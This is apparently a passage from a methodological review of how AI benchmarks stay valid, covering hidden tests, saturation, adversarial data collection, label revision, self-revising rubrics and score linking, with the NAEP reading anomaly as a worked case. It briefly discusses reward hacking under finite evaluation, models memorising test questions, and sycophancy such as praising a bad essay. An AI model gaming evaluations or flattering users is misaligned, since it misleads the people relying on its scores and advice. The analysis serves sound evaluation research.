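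Whether changing the distribution helps also depends on which skills gain weight. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. They compared public benchmarks with hidden ones that weighted the skills somewhat differently. When language models made the companies' decisions, hiding the benchmarks narrowed the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. In one of those three, a clinical benchmark, the hidden version moved credit from medical knowledge to general reasoning, where the companies were stronger, so their scores rose although customers were no better served.

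When the hidden benchmarks used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs. This fits the distinction between new questions and new coverage, but it is weak evidence about incentives. In separate runs that used simple rules instead of language models, 93 to 96 per cent of the effect came from scoring the same skills differently. Those simulated companies couldn't tell which benchmarks were hidden, so they could not have broadened their work in response. Dave and colleagues say that their simulation does not predict how any real market will behave.

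### What developers believe and what evaluators notice

Truong and colleagues argue that developers have recently tended to be well informed about new capabilities, and mention OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But a well-informed developer may also know the evaluator's earlier tests and publications, and correctly guess what the evaluator can't measure. Outsiders can rarely check what a developer believes. The result on leakage also assumes that the developer's beliefs are accurate at first, because it describes how a good starting point deteriorates. A developer that wrongly expected a hidden test of poetry would waste effort on poems from the first round.

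The developer in the game submits one model and cares about its average score. A developer that could submit many models and publish only the best result, as some companies could on Chatbot Arena, might prefer several specialised models, hoping that one gets a lucky draw.

The evaluator's job is even harder. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators can find gaps in a test through user reports, coverage reviews, and checks on whether different subsets of tasks give different rankings. They justify their mathematics by describing users who meet tasks at random and complain more often about worse failures. Sycophancy fits this description poorly, because a user may be delighted when the model calls their bad essay brilliant. Such essays could then stay missing from the test even though the failure is serious.

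*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It assumes that systems produce longer and more complicated outputs as they improve, so the effective coverage of an evaluation stays the same or falls. Neither paper establishes its assumption with data. Truong and colleagues leave the measurement of ρ for real evaluators to future work, but one of their figures suggests that ρ may be low. HELM, a broad public suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

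### The record of refreshed benchmarks

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known attempts to keep changing a test. Its questions came from recent mathematics contests, news articles, papers and data sets, and all had objectively correct answers. Its developers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the new questions private for a month.

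Evidence from programming problems supports using recent questions. White and colleagues cite findings that models did much worse on problems from the website Codeforces that appeared after the models' training data ended. On older problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

After two updates to LiveBench, the ranking of models had hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, and average scores had fallen by about 1.2 per cent. This shows that small updates needn't disrupt a leaderboard. We can learn less from it about the value of refreshing, since the rankings were bound to be similar when roughly nine in ten questions carried over each time. Nobody compared LiveBench with a frozen copy to see whether scores on the frozen copy became more misleading.

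An overall average can also hide a lower score on the private sixth of the questions. If a model that would otherwise get 60 per cent right has memorised all the public questions, it would score about 93 per cent overall on a test with equally weighted questions. Reporting the private score separately would reveal the difference, although with about 167 questions that score would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

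LiveBench has changed its coverage as well as its questions. The first update added a spatial reasoning task, and the benchmark has grown from six categories to the seven listed in *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of best performance. But LiveBench's developers choose what to replace mainly by age and difficulty, and a test can get harder without getting closer to what users need. The same is true of collecting cases that current models fail. LiveBench also requires objective answers, which excludes requests such as writing a travel guide and would exclude most feedback on essays.

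Models can quickly master new questions of a familiar kind. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, has new problems every year. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The average score, weighted towards stronger models, was about 89 per cent on AIME 2025, close to the 92 per cent on GSM8K, which dates from 2021. Some of the models may have trained on the 2025 problems after the contest, so part of their AIME score could come from memorisation.

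Zhu and colleagues also pooled successive versions of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that regularly adds new problems. To do so, they had to assume that the problems did not get harder or easier from one version to the next.

### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. They chose the benchmarks mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and added some to cover more languages and formats. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable.

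They measured this with an index based on the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

SE is the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance would explain. Akhtar and colleagues called values of 0.7 or more high saturation, and found 29 of the 60 benchmarks at that level. The index measures only how close the top models are to each other, and it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored 30 per cent would therefore count as saturated.

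The figure of 29 also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Because a few benchmarks had enormous test sets, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the first- and fifth-ranked models score 90 and 86 per cent, this method gives an index of 0.86, or high saturation. The usual standard error would give 0.05, or low saturation. When the researchers tried the usual calculation, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

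Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index includes the standard error, which falls as the number of questions rises.

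Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks. They reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster, and warn benchmark developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. If the true saturation rate were 25 per cent for private benchmarks and about 50 per cent for public ones, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the two groups would look alike.

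Saturation and misleading scores are also different problems. Even a hidden benchmark will saturate if models master what it tests, which is good news. A public benchmark can keep separating the top models because some developers have prepared for it more than others. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes and rotating hidden subsets, but they treated every benchmark in their data as unchanging, so they didn't test either remedy.

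### What secrecy costs

Forty of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data. Nearly all were public, so outsiders could look for these problems. White and colleagues, for example, found a programming question in another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the language model judge had rejected a correct solution. If the questions and answers had been secret, only the benchmark's owner could have found the mistake.

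Undiscovered errors in a benchmark can also look like a limit on what models can do. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found faulty tests in many of the tasks that models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Some of these tests rejected working code. A research team that saw only its total score on a hidden benchmark might conclude that its method had stopped improving, when the remaining failures were due to faulty tests.

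A hidden test is rarely hidden equally from everyone. An evaluator can run an open model on its own computers, but usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial one. Developers of commercial models may therefore see questions that others can't. Whoever holds the hidden test also has an advantage. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that organisations have a stronger incentive to shape an evaluation in their favour as more depends on the scores and as the design becomes easier to influence. Such influence is harder for outsiders to detect if they can't read the questions.

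Publishing hidden questions after a delay, as LiveBench does a month after adding them, lets outsiders find errors, though late. Disclosing what a hidden test covers is harder. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be less accountable to the public, and this is difficult to avoid in their game, because telling the public which tasks the test leaves out also tells the developer which tasks are safe to neglect. An independent reviewer could check the questions and the coverage in confidence, provided that the reviewer doesn't also work for one of the developers.

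## Does the evaluation data stay representative as failures are added and criteria change?

Evaluation data is representative if its mix of cases matches the situations the team wants to draw conclusions about. A team usually finds a missing case when somebody notices a failure, such as the flattered essay, and then adds it to the benchmark along with others like it. The benchmark then detects those failures, but its mix of cases moves away from what users send. Changing the criteria causes a different problem, because people chose and labelled the old cases with the old criteria in mind.

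### Two hundred known failures

Suppose a team draws 1,000 cases at random from real use, and its model passes 950 of them. Over the next few months the team collects 200 more cases, all of which the model fails, and adds them to the benchmark. The same model now passes 950 cases out of 1,200, so its score drops from 95 to 79.2 per cent. Then the team trains a new model, which passes 150 of the 200 collected failures but only 930 of the 1,000 random cases:

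| Cases | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random cases | 95% | 93% |
| 200 collected failures | 0% | 75% |
| All 1,200 together | 79.2% | 90% |

The combined score rises by nearly 11 points, although the new model does slightly worse on what users actually send. (The fall could still be luck. If the new model fixed 35 of the random cases that the old one failed and broke 55 that it passed, the standard error of the two-point difference would be about one point.)

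The comparison on the collected failures is also biased against the old model, which scores zero there only because the team picked cases it had failed. Another equally good model would pass some of them, since two models rarely fail on exactly the same cases. If the old model's answers vary between runs, it would also pass a few on a second attempt. The team should rerun it before crediting the new model with all 150.

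The simplest remedy is to report results on the random sample and the collected failures separately. The first shows how often the model fails in use, and the second shows whether the team has fixed the problems it knows about. A team with both figures may still prefer the new model, perhaps because the old failures harmed people and the new ones are trivial.

If the team wants a single number, it can use sampling weights, which make each case count in proportion to the share of real use it stands for. The old model failed 50 of the 1,000 random cases, so about 5 per cent of real use consists of cases that it fails. After the additions, the benchmark has 250 such cases to represent that 5 per cent. Each should therefore count as 50/250, or one fifth, and each of the other 950 cases should count as one. If the new model passes 35 of the original 50 failures, 150 of the added 200 and 895 of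 the rest, its weighted score is

$$\frac{895+0.2\times(35+150)}{1000}=93.2\%.$$

The old model's weighted score is still 95 per cent, so the new model no longer appears to be ahead.

These weights are correct only if the 200 additions are a random sample of everything the old model fails, and collected failures rarely are. Testers look where they expect trouble, and users report what annoys them, so they rarely report flattery. If the team doesn't know how likely each kind of failure was to be collected, it can't calculate correct weights and should report the sets separately.

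Even with correct weights, the collected failures barely improve the overall estimate. They roughly halve the standard error of the new model's pass rate on the old model's failures, from about 6 points to 3. But those failures make up only 5 per cent of real use, so the overall score becomes more precise by less than a fifth of a point. To learn how well the model does in general, the team needs more random cases, including new ones drawn from time to time because users' requests change.

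### Writing cases to fool a model

Some researchers build data sets by collecting models' failures. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Over three rounds, people wrote statements meant to fool a model, and the researchers trained a new model on the results for people to try to fool next. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, introduced a web platform that collects data in the same way for several tasks, by having people try to fool current models. They hoped the field would progress faster this way than with fixed benchmarks.

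Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that people who try to fool a model may write odd examples or concentrate on the few kinds that models find hard. The data would then lack easier cases that a good system must also handle. Defenders of this way of collecting data reply that this happens only if collection stops too soon. Once developers retrain the model, they argue, the old tricks stop working and people have to find new ones, so over many rounds the examples should cover most of the task.

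Two experiments bear on this dispute because they show whether a collection of failures covers ordinary cases, although both studied training data rather than tests. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Writers in the first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model.

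The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. These are the results for a third model, RoBERTa, as the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 |
| Questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 48.0 | 72.5 |
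| Only questions that did fool BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 |

Training models on questions that fooled BERT improved their results on other questions of that kind but worsened them on ordinary questions. It also usually worsened their results on 12 existing data sets from a variety of sources. This supports Bowman and Dahl's objection.

The middle row of the table suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers sampled from all the questions written to fool BERT, including the unsuccessful ones, RoBERTa kept most of the gain and lost much less on ordinary questions. BERT and ELECTRA also did better on ordinary questions with this mixture than with successful questions alone. A team that collects failures should probably also keep the attempts that didn't fool the model, although these aren't a random sample of real use either.

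Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, so their experiment couldn't test the defenders' claim about many rounds. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of natural language inference data on ten passages, which let them finish a round in about a day. One group of writers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second faced a model that never changed, and a third had no model. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

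For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the best model. Adding more of them soon stopped helping, but the adversarial statements continued to improve the model, especially those written against the retrained model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on this last group made 26 per cent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. The adversarial statements were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar, contrary to what Bowman and Dahl feared.

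This is good evidence for the defenders, but it has limits. The test statements concerned the same ten passages as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would carry over to new passages. Experts wrote the test without using a model, but they wrote it to be challenging, so it may resemble the adversarial statements more than ordinary use does. In both experiments, ordinary data was better in the short run, and that result applies to a research team that collects failures once or twice.

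In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the easy examples out of existing test sets, using 18 models to decide which were easy. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models tested. In smaller experiments on *Adversarial NLI* and a similar data set, the tests were disproportionately hard for the model that people had been trying to fool.

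Kaushik and colleagues' figures show the same thing on a small scale. Before the extra training, BERT and RoBERTa did about equally well on the ordinary questions, with 32.5 and 32.7 per cent exact matches. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT necessarily got none exactly right, while RoBERTa got 7.3 per cent. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers put both at about 17. RoBERTa's low score shows that most of these questions were hard for both models, so the set is useful for finding weaknesses. But a team that wants to use collected failures to rank several models should collect them against all of the models.

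### Why later rounds may not help

Even if people found failures perfectly, there would be a limit to what repeated collection can guarantee. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed the following loop:

1. Developers train a model on the current mix of data. It gets at most a share ε of that mix wrong.
2. Annotators find the cases in real use that this model gets wrong.
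3. The next mix gives equal weight to the starting data and to the failures of each model so far.
4. After the last round, all the models vote on each case, and the majority answer counts.

With three rounds, the final error is of the order of ε². To see why, suppose the starting data matches real use. The majority is wrong only where at least two of the three models are wrong. Half of the second model's training mix consists of the first model's failures, so the second model can get at most a share 2ε of those wrong. The first model fails on at most a share ε of all cases, so the two fail together on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The majority vote is therefore wrong on at most

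$$2\varepsilon^2+3\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^2=11\varepsilon^2$$

of all cases. If ε is 5 per cent, that is 2.75 per cent. If ε is 1 per cent, it is 0.11 per cent.

Adding more rounds does not improve the order of this guarantee. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a task on which the loop can still end with an error of at least ε²/8. They attribute this to forgetting. By the twentieth round, each of the 20 sources in the mix has 5 per cent of the weight, so a model that gets 5 per cent of the mix wrong could be failing on every case from one source. An old failure can likewise return unnoticed in a benchmark that has grown for years, unless the team reports results for each batch of cases separately.

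The theorem allows for improvement after the third round. At ε = 5 per cent, three rounds guarantee 2.75 per cent and the lower limit is 0.03 per cent, so a particular project may well keep improving between the two. Wallace and colleagues' models did improve well beyond the third round, but the researchers trained each new model on all the data so far and didn't take a vote.

Shirali and colleagues found that a more elaborate design has a better guarantee. It runs the three-round loop three times, collects the failures of each majority vote for the next run, and takes a majority of the three majorities. This requires nine rounds of model building and gives an error of the order of ε³. They prove that the second level does not square the error again, which would have given the ε⁴ they had hoped for.

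All these guarantees depend on generous assumptions. A perfect model must exist, developers must reach an error of ε on every mix, and the starting data must be close to real use. There must also be enough data that sampling error doesn't matter. Annotators must find failures in the proportions in which they occur in real use, which the sampling weights also required. These assumptions make the positive results a weaker guide to practice, but they strengthen the negative result, because the loop can stall even when they hold.

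To see whether stalling is common, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on two existing data sets, one for images and one for natural language inference. They kept only examples that some model could classify correctly, so zero error was possible. The majority vote's average error never reached zero, and on the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The simulations used small models and reweighted old examples instead of asking people for new ones, so they can't show what would happen with inventive human annotators.

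### Collecting wrong labels along with the failures

A benchmark can mark a correct answer as a failure because the label is wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels in a large pool are wrong, and the model is wrong on 1 per cent of cases. About two thirds of the apparent failures will then be correct answers with wrong labels. A team that adds every apparent failure to its benchmark will therefore mostly add wrongly labelled cases. Their share grows as the model improves, because its real mistakes become rarer while the wrong labels remain.

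Shirali and colleagues prove a version of this. They suppose that a small share δ of all cases, larger than ε, have random labels. No model can do well on those cases, so annotators keep returning them as failures. They make up a substantial part of the mix for a number of rounds on the order of δ/ε, however rare they are in real use. A model trained on that mix may do unexpectedly badly on the correctly labelled cases.

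One precaution is to check the label of every failure before adding it. Wallace and colleagues had at least three other people label each statement, brought in two more if the first three disagreed, and kept the statement only if four of the five then agreed. This removes most wrong labels, but it also removes statements that people legitimately read in different ways, so the finished set covers only the unambiguous part of the task.

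### When the criteria change

Suppose the imaginary sycophancy team adds the criterion "The response does not praise the user's work beyond its merit". The team can regrade its stored transcripts to fill in the missing labels, but this won't add any cases in which a user presents work.

Say that in 10 of the 500 questions the user happens to mention something they wrote. The team regrades those ten transcripts and finds that the model passes five. The standard error of this 50 per cent pass rate is

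$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10}}\approx 0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. Having more people grade the same ten transcripts would hardly help. With 200 suitable cases, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would run from 43 to 57 per cent. The ten are also there by accident, so they may be nothing like the essays that users bring.

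A team can regrade stored outputs if it kept the whole exchange, including any instructions to the model, and if the behaviour being graded had a chance to appear. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of emotional support, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They had found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, for "advice restraint", which means holding back advice when a user wants to be heard. The average over all nine criteria fell by only 0.32.

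The researchers regraded the same stored responses after their rubric changed, and the score for advice restraint differed by 2.53 points. This close match is less impressive because the criterion's wording had not changed. The regrading was still informative, since advice restraint remained the lowest-scoring of the eleven criteria, four of which were new.

Huang, Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5 had lost the ability to listen or just wasn't using it. They couldn't tell from stored responses, so they ran their 30 scenarios again with an instruction to reflect and validate rather than advise. The score rose by 3.46 points, or about half that according to two judges from other companies. A team likewise needs new samples if a criterion concerns how the model would respond to a different reply from the user, or how consistent it is over repeated attempts at one question. The team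 can't get those samples if the old model is no longer available.

The rules for which data to keep may also leave gaps. If Wallace and colleagues had later wanted to measure how models handle ambiguous statements, their own filter would already have removed most of those statements. A team that expects its criteria to change should keep the cases it rejects and note the reason for each.

### Experts who changed their labels

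Labels can need revising even when the criteria stay the same, because labellers can make mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DeepFact* by asking PhD students to judge whether the scientific literature supported claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The students had published in the relevant fields, and each report answered a question that the student labelling it had proposed.

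To check the experts' labels, the researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest. They had put errors in most of these claims, for example by reversing cause and effect. The experts labelled only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly, although they often reported high confidence.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues then let AI agents dispute the labels. An agent checked each claim and had to present evidence when it disagreed with the current label. The expert changed the label if they judged the agent's case stronger than the existing one. The researchers scored the agent only after these decisions. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the labels were correct on 90.9 per cent of the hidden claims.

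The published breakdown of who corrected whom matches the first of these rounds, in which accuracy rose to about 80 per cent:

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | What happened | Share of hidden claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Expert corrected the label | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Expert kept the wrong label | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Expert kept the right label | 13.3% |
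| Right | Wrong | Agent misled the expert | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Label stayed right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Label stayed wrong | 11.2% |

The experts rejected most of the agents' bad advice, so they were not simply deferring to them. But where the experts and the agents were both wrong, the label stayed wrong. The procedure can easily miss these cases because only a disagreement leads to a review.

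Reviewing only disagreements also makes an agent look more accurate. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that their checking agent agreed with 84.6 per cent of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. They then had experts review the disagreements, and some labels were wrong or out of date. According to one label, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events, but later studies with longer follow-up have reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. After the review, the agent's estimated accuracy rose to 94.7 per cent. It could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the claims on which the agent and the label agreed, where both could be wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would remove this bias.

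In *DeepFact*, the hidden claims partly serve that purpose, but they are much more likely to be wrong than the other claims in the test set. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, while only 27 per cent of the others were unsupported. On a simple supported-or-not score, someone who rejected every claim would therefore have got 84 per cent of the hidden claims right and 27 per cent of the others.

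The 90.9 per cent figure may therefore be a poor estimate of how accurate the labels are on ordinary claims. If the experts ended up right on 95 per cent of the planted errors and 70 per cent of the true claims, they would score about 91 per cent on the hidden set but only 77 per cent on the ordinary mix. If they were right on 90 per cent of the planted errors and 96 per cent of the true claims, they would score about 91 per cent on the hidden set and 94 per cent on the ordinary mix. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would show whether 90.9 per cent is a good estimate for ordinary claims.

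The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. Revising the test set took less effort than labelling it the first time, which accounted for about two thirds of the work. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the three rounds of review. When the researchers simulated reviewing only half the disagreements, final accuracy was 85.3 per cent instead of 90.9.

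Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that repeated revision can gradually fit a benchmark to the reasoning style of the agents that propose the changes. In their case, two of the three agents were versions of their own checking system, which then got the highest score on the benchmark. They plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5 per cent of the labels.

### Rubrics that revise themselves

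In *DeepFact* the experts changed labels under fixed definitions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, describe a system in which a language model also rewrites the criteria. It judges how human-like a chatbot's conversation is, a quality that people recognise more easily than they can define. (The participants in the EvalGen study had similar trouble with much simpler outputs.)

The system starts with 50 conversations, each with responses from four chatbots. Three experts had rated all 200 responses as fatal, poor or good, and the researchers chose conversations where the experts agreed on every response. A language model drafts a rubric from these ratings, and another model grades the responses with it. Where the grades differ from the experts' ratings, the system looks for a fault in the rubric and revises it.

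In one conversation, a user kept telling the chatbot to stop talking, and it replied that it would stop and keep them company quietly. The experts rated this reply lower than the model did. The rubric's criterion had been whether a reply's length suited the topic, and the system changed it to whether the length suited the user's request.

Over ten revisions, agreement with the experts on the quality of responses rose from 65.4 to 86.6 per cent. The system was learning from these same responses, so the rise could partly reflect a rubric fitted to those 200 ratings. Lin and colleagues therefore had the same kind of expert panel rate 712 responses in 178 new conversations. They compared pairs of responses to the same conversation and checked whether the rubric's ratings matched the experts' preference or tie. The ratings matched on 78 per cent of 355 pairs, compared with 58 per cent for the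 best of nine other methods. When the researchers left out the experts' ties and gave half credit for a wrongly declared tie, the gap shrank to 87 against 85 per cent, so most of the advantage came from identifying when two responses were equally good.

This check is independent because the ratings were not used to develop the rubric, but it covers only the 51 per cent of the 712 responses on which the experts agreed unanimously. The system also generated the new conversations itself, with its rubric as one of the inputs. It drew on 1,767 real conversations to do so, but nobody tested the rubric on those directly. The check would therefore miss any kind of failure that is absent from both the rubric and the generated conversations.

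The generated benchmark isn't representative of real use. The system replaces conversations until the strongest of four models averages between 60 and 75 out of 100 and the four rank in an order the researchers fixed beforehand. The strongest model's score of 69.5 therefore doesn't show how human-like it is with real users, and the ranking doesn't confirm that the benchmark works.

As the system revises itself, it collects new human ratings only when it finds a recurring failure that its criteria don't fully cover. A language model checks for this, and if it wrongly marks a failure as covered by an existing criterion, no human looks at that failure. Lin and colleagues have tested one full cycle of revision, so it is too early to know whether the rubric would stay close to people's judgements over many cycles.

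Huang, Liu and colleagues rely even less on people. Their rubric for emotional support began with nine handwritten criteria. The system dropped two as redundant, and a language model then proposed new ones. The system kept a change only if it raised the product of four measures: how well the rubric separates models, how stable its scores are, how well it works on new scenarios, and how little its criteria overlap. None of these measures uses human ratings, so a criterion could do well on all four while measuring something that no user cares about.

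They defend this by arguing that people agree too little about emotional support to provide a standard, with a correlation of only about 0.45 between raters. Instead, they check whether judge models from different companies agree with one another. On 74 real conversations, their main judge's scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with the scores of three other judges. The correlation with the participants' own ratings was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

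Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in validity remains. Judge models, like benchmarks, can agree closely and still share a mistake. Low agreement between individual raters is a reason to average over more of them. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.45, the average of ten raters would correlate with the average of another ten at about 0.89, which would be steady enough to check a revised rubric against.

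## Can results be compared after the benchmark has changed?

A revised benchmark can measure the construct better but make progress over time harder to track. This happened with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which regularly tests samples of pupils across the United States. Its 1986 results seemed to show that nine- and 17-year-olds had become much worse readers in only two years.

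### A fall in reading scores

NAEP's officials delayed publishing the result by at least four months while they looked for an explanation (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly over the same period, which made a general collapse in reading less plausible.

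The test had changed too. The plans in *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) included a new definition of each age group and a single testing period in spring instead of three across the school year. The reading questions had shared booklets with writing tasks in 1984, but in 1986 they shared them with mathematics and science. These changes seemed unimportant because many of the reading questions were the same.

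Education Week (1988) reported that a review panel blamed the changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. The 1984 and 1986 results couldn't show who was right, because both the pupils and the test had changed.

In 1988 NAEP tested how much of an earlier fall in scores came from changes to the test rather than a real decline among pupils. It gave the 1984 version to one random group of pupils and the 1986 version to another. Both groups came from the same population, so any difference between their averages, beyond chance, had to come from the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average fell from 290 on the old version in 1984 to 280 on the new version in 1986. If pupils in 1988 averaged 290 on the old version and 281 on the new one, the new version lowered the average by 9 points, and only one point of the earlier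 fall could be a real decline.

The new analysis confirmed that the change in design was the most likely cause, as Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its report on trends. Zwick (1992) more cautiously attributed the apparent drop in part to changes in the order and context of the questions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the full investigation. Testers learned from the episode not to change the measure when measuring change, a rule usually credited to Beaton and Zwick.

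The rule is hard to follow for long, because a test that never changes falls behind what schools teach. NAEP therefore ran two tests. The long-term trend test allows comparisons back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. The main test follows the curriculum, and its trend lines start only in the early 1990s. The two trends don't quite match in the years they overlap, but this needn't mean that either is wrong, since the tests cover slightly different things.

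Even the trend test changed in 2004, when NAEP began to allow accommodations for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. This time, however, NAEP ran the old and modified versions in the same year. Continuing to run a second test also takes money and political will. The 2024–25 round of the trend test covered 9- and 13-year-olds, but in February 2025 the Education Department cancelled the part for 17-year-olds, who had last taken the test in 2012.

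### Joining old scores to new ones

The most direct way to compare old and new results is to rerun the old models on the new benchmark. A machine-learning team can do this if it has kept the models, whereas NAEP could not call back the pupils of 1984 to sit the 1986 test. The team must also keep the old prompts, tools and settings, or it will repeat NAEP's mistake. Reruns are impossible when a company has withdrawn the model, and they can be expensive when there are many models.

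A method that takes less work is to carry some questions over from the old version to the new one and compare systems on these alone. The comparison is less precise because it uses fewer questions. If 100 of 500 questions carry over, the standard error at 70 per cent accuracy is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 on all 500. The shared questions also need the same wording, scoring and context in both versions, and the context of the NAEP questions changed even though their wording did not.

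Chain-linking can connect scores from two versions of a benchmark even if the versions share no items. Statisticians use it for price indices when the basket of goods changes. They price both baskets during an overlap period, then use price changes in the new basket to continue the old series. Similarly, a research team can test a few systems on both versions of its benchmark. If those systems average 80 on the old version and 65 on the new one, the team adds 15 points to later scores on the new version to continue the old series.

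Errors build up along the chain. If each link is typically off by 2 points and the errors are independent, a series with four links is typically off by 4 points. A constant adjustment also fails near the top of the scale. With an adjustment of 15 points, a system that scores 90 on the new version would get 105 on the old scale, which is above the maximum.

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for this sort of problem, cannot produce such impossible scores. It gives every system an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

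$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Solving the equation for θ converts a score into an ability, θ = *b* + ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

Take a system that scores 90 per cent on a suite in which every question has difficulty 0. Its ability is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the team then moves to a suite of difficulty 2, the system should get

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.2-2)}}\approx 0.55,$$

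or 55 per cent. The score has dropped by 35 points with no decline in the system. A new system that scores 65 per cent on the harder suite has an ability of about 2.6, so it is better than the old one although its score looks much worse.

The team works out that the new suite has difficulty 2 by testing systems on both suites. A system that scores 73 per cent on the old suite has ability 1. If it scores 27 per cent on the new one, the new suite must be 2 units harder. The team can check this with a second system. If that system scores 50 per cent on the old suite, it should score about 12 per cent on the new one. If it scores 30 per cent instead, and there are enough questions to rule out luck, a single gap in difficulty can't explain both systems' scores.

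A benchmark close to saturation makes a poor link. With *n* questions of equal difficulty, the standard error of the estimated ability is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}.$$

The standard error of a system's log-odds of answering correctly, estimated from 100 questions, is about 0.2 if it scores 50 per cent, 0.33 at 90 per cent and 1.0 at 99 per cent. A team that waits until its best systems score 99 per cent will therefore have trouble telling how much harder the new benchmark is, unless weaker systems with middling scores on the old one also get some of the new questions right. It is better for the team to run both versions while its systems still get clearly different scores on the old one.

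### When the link is wrong

Linking assumes that the two versions measure the same construct and the systems or questions used for the link behave normally. Both assumptions can easily fail in a project that optimises for its benchmark.

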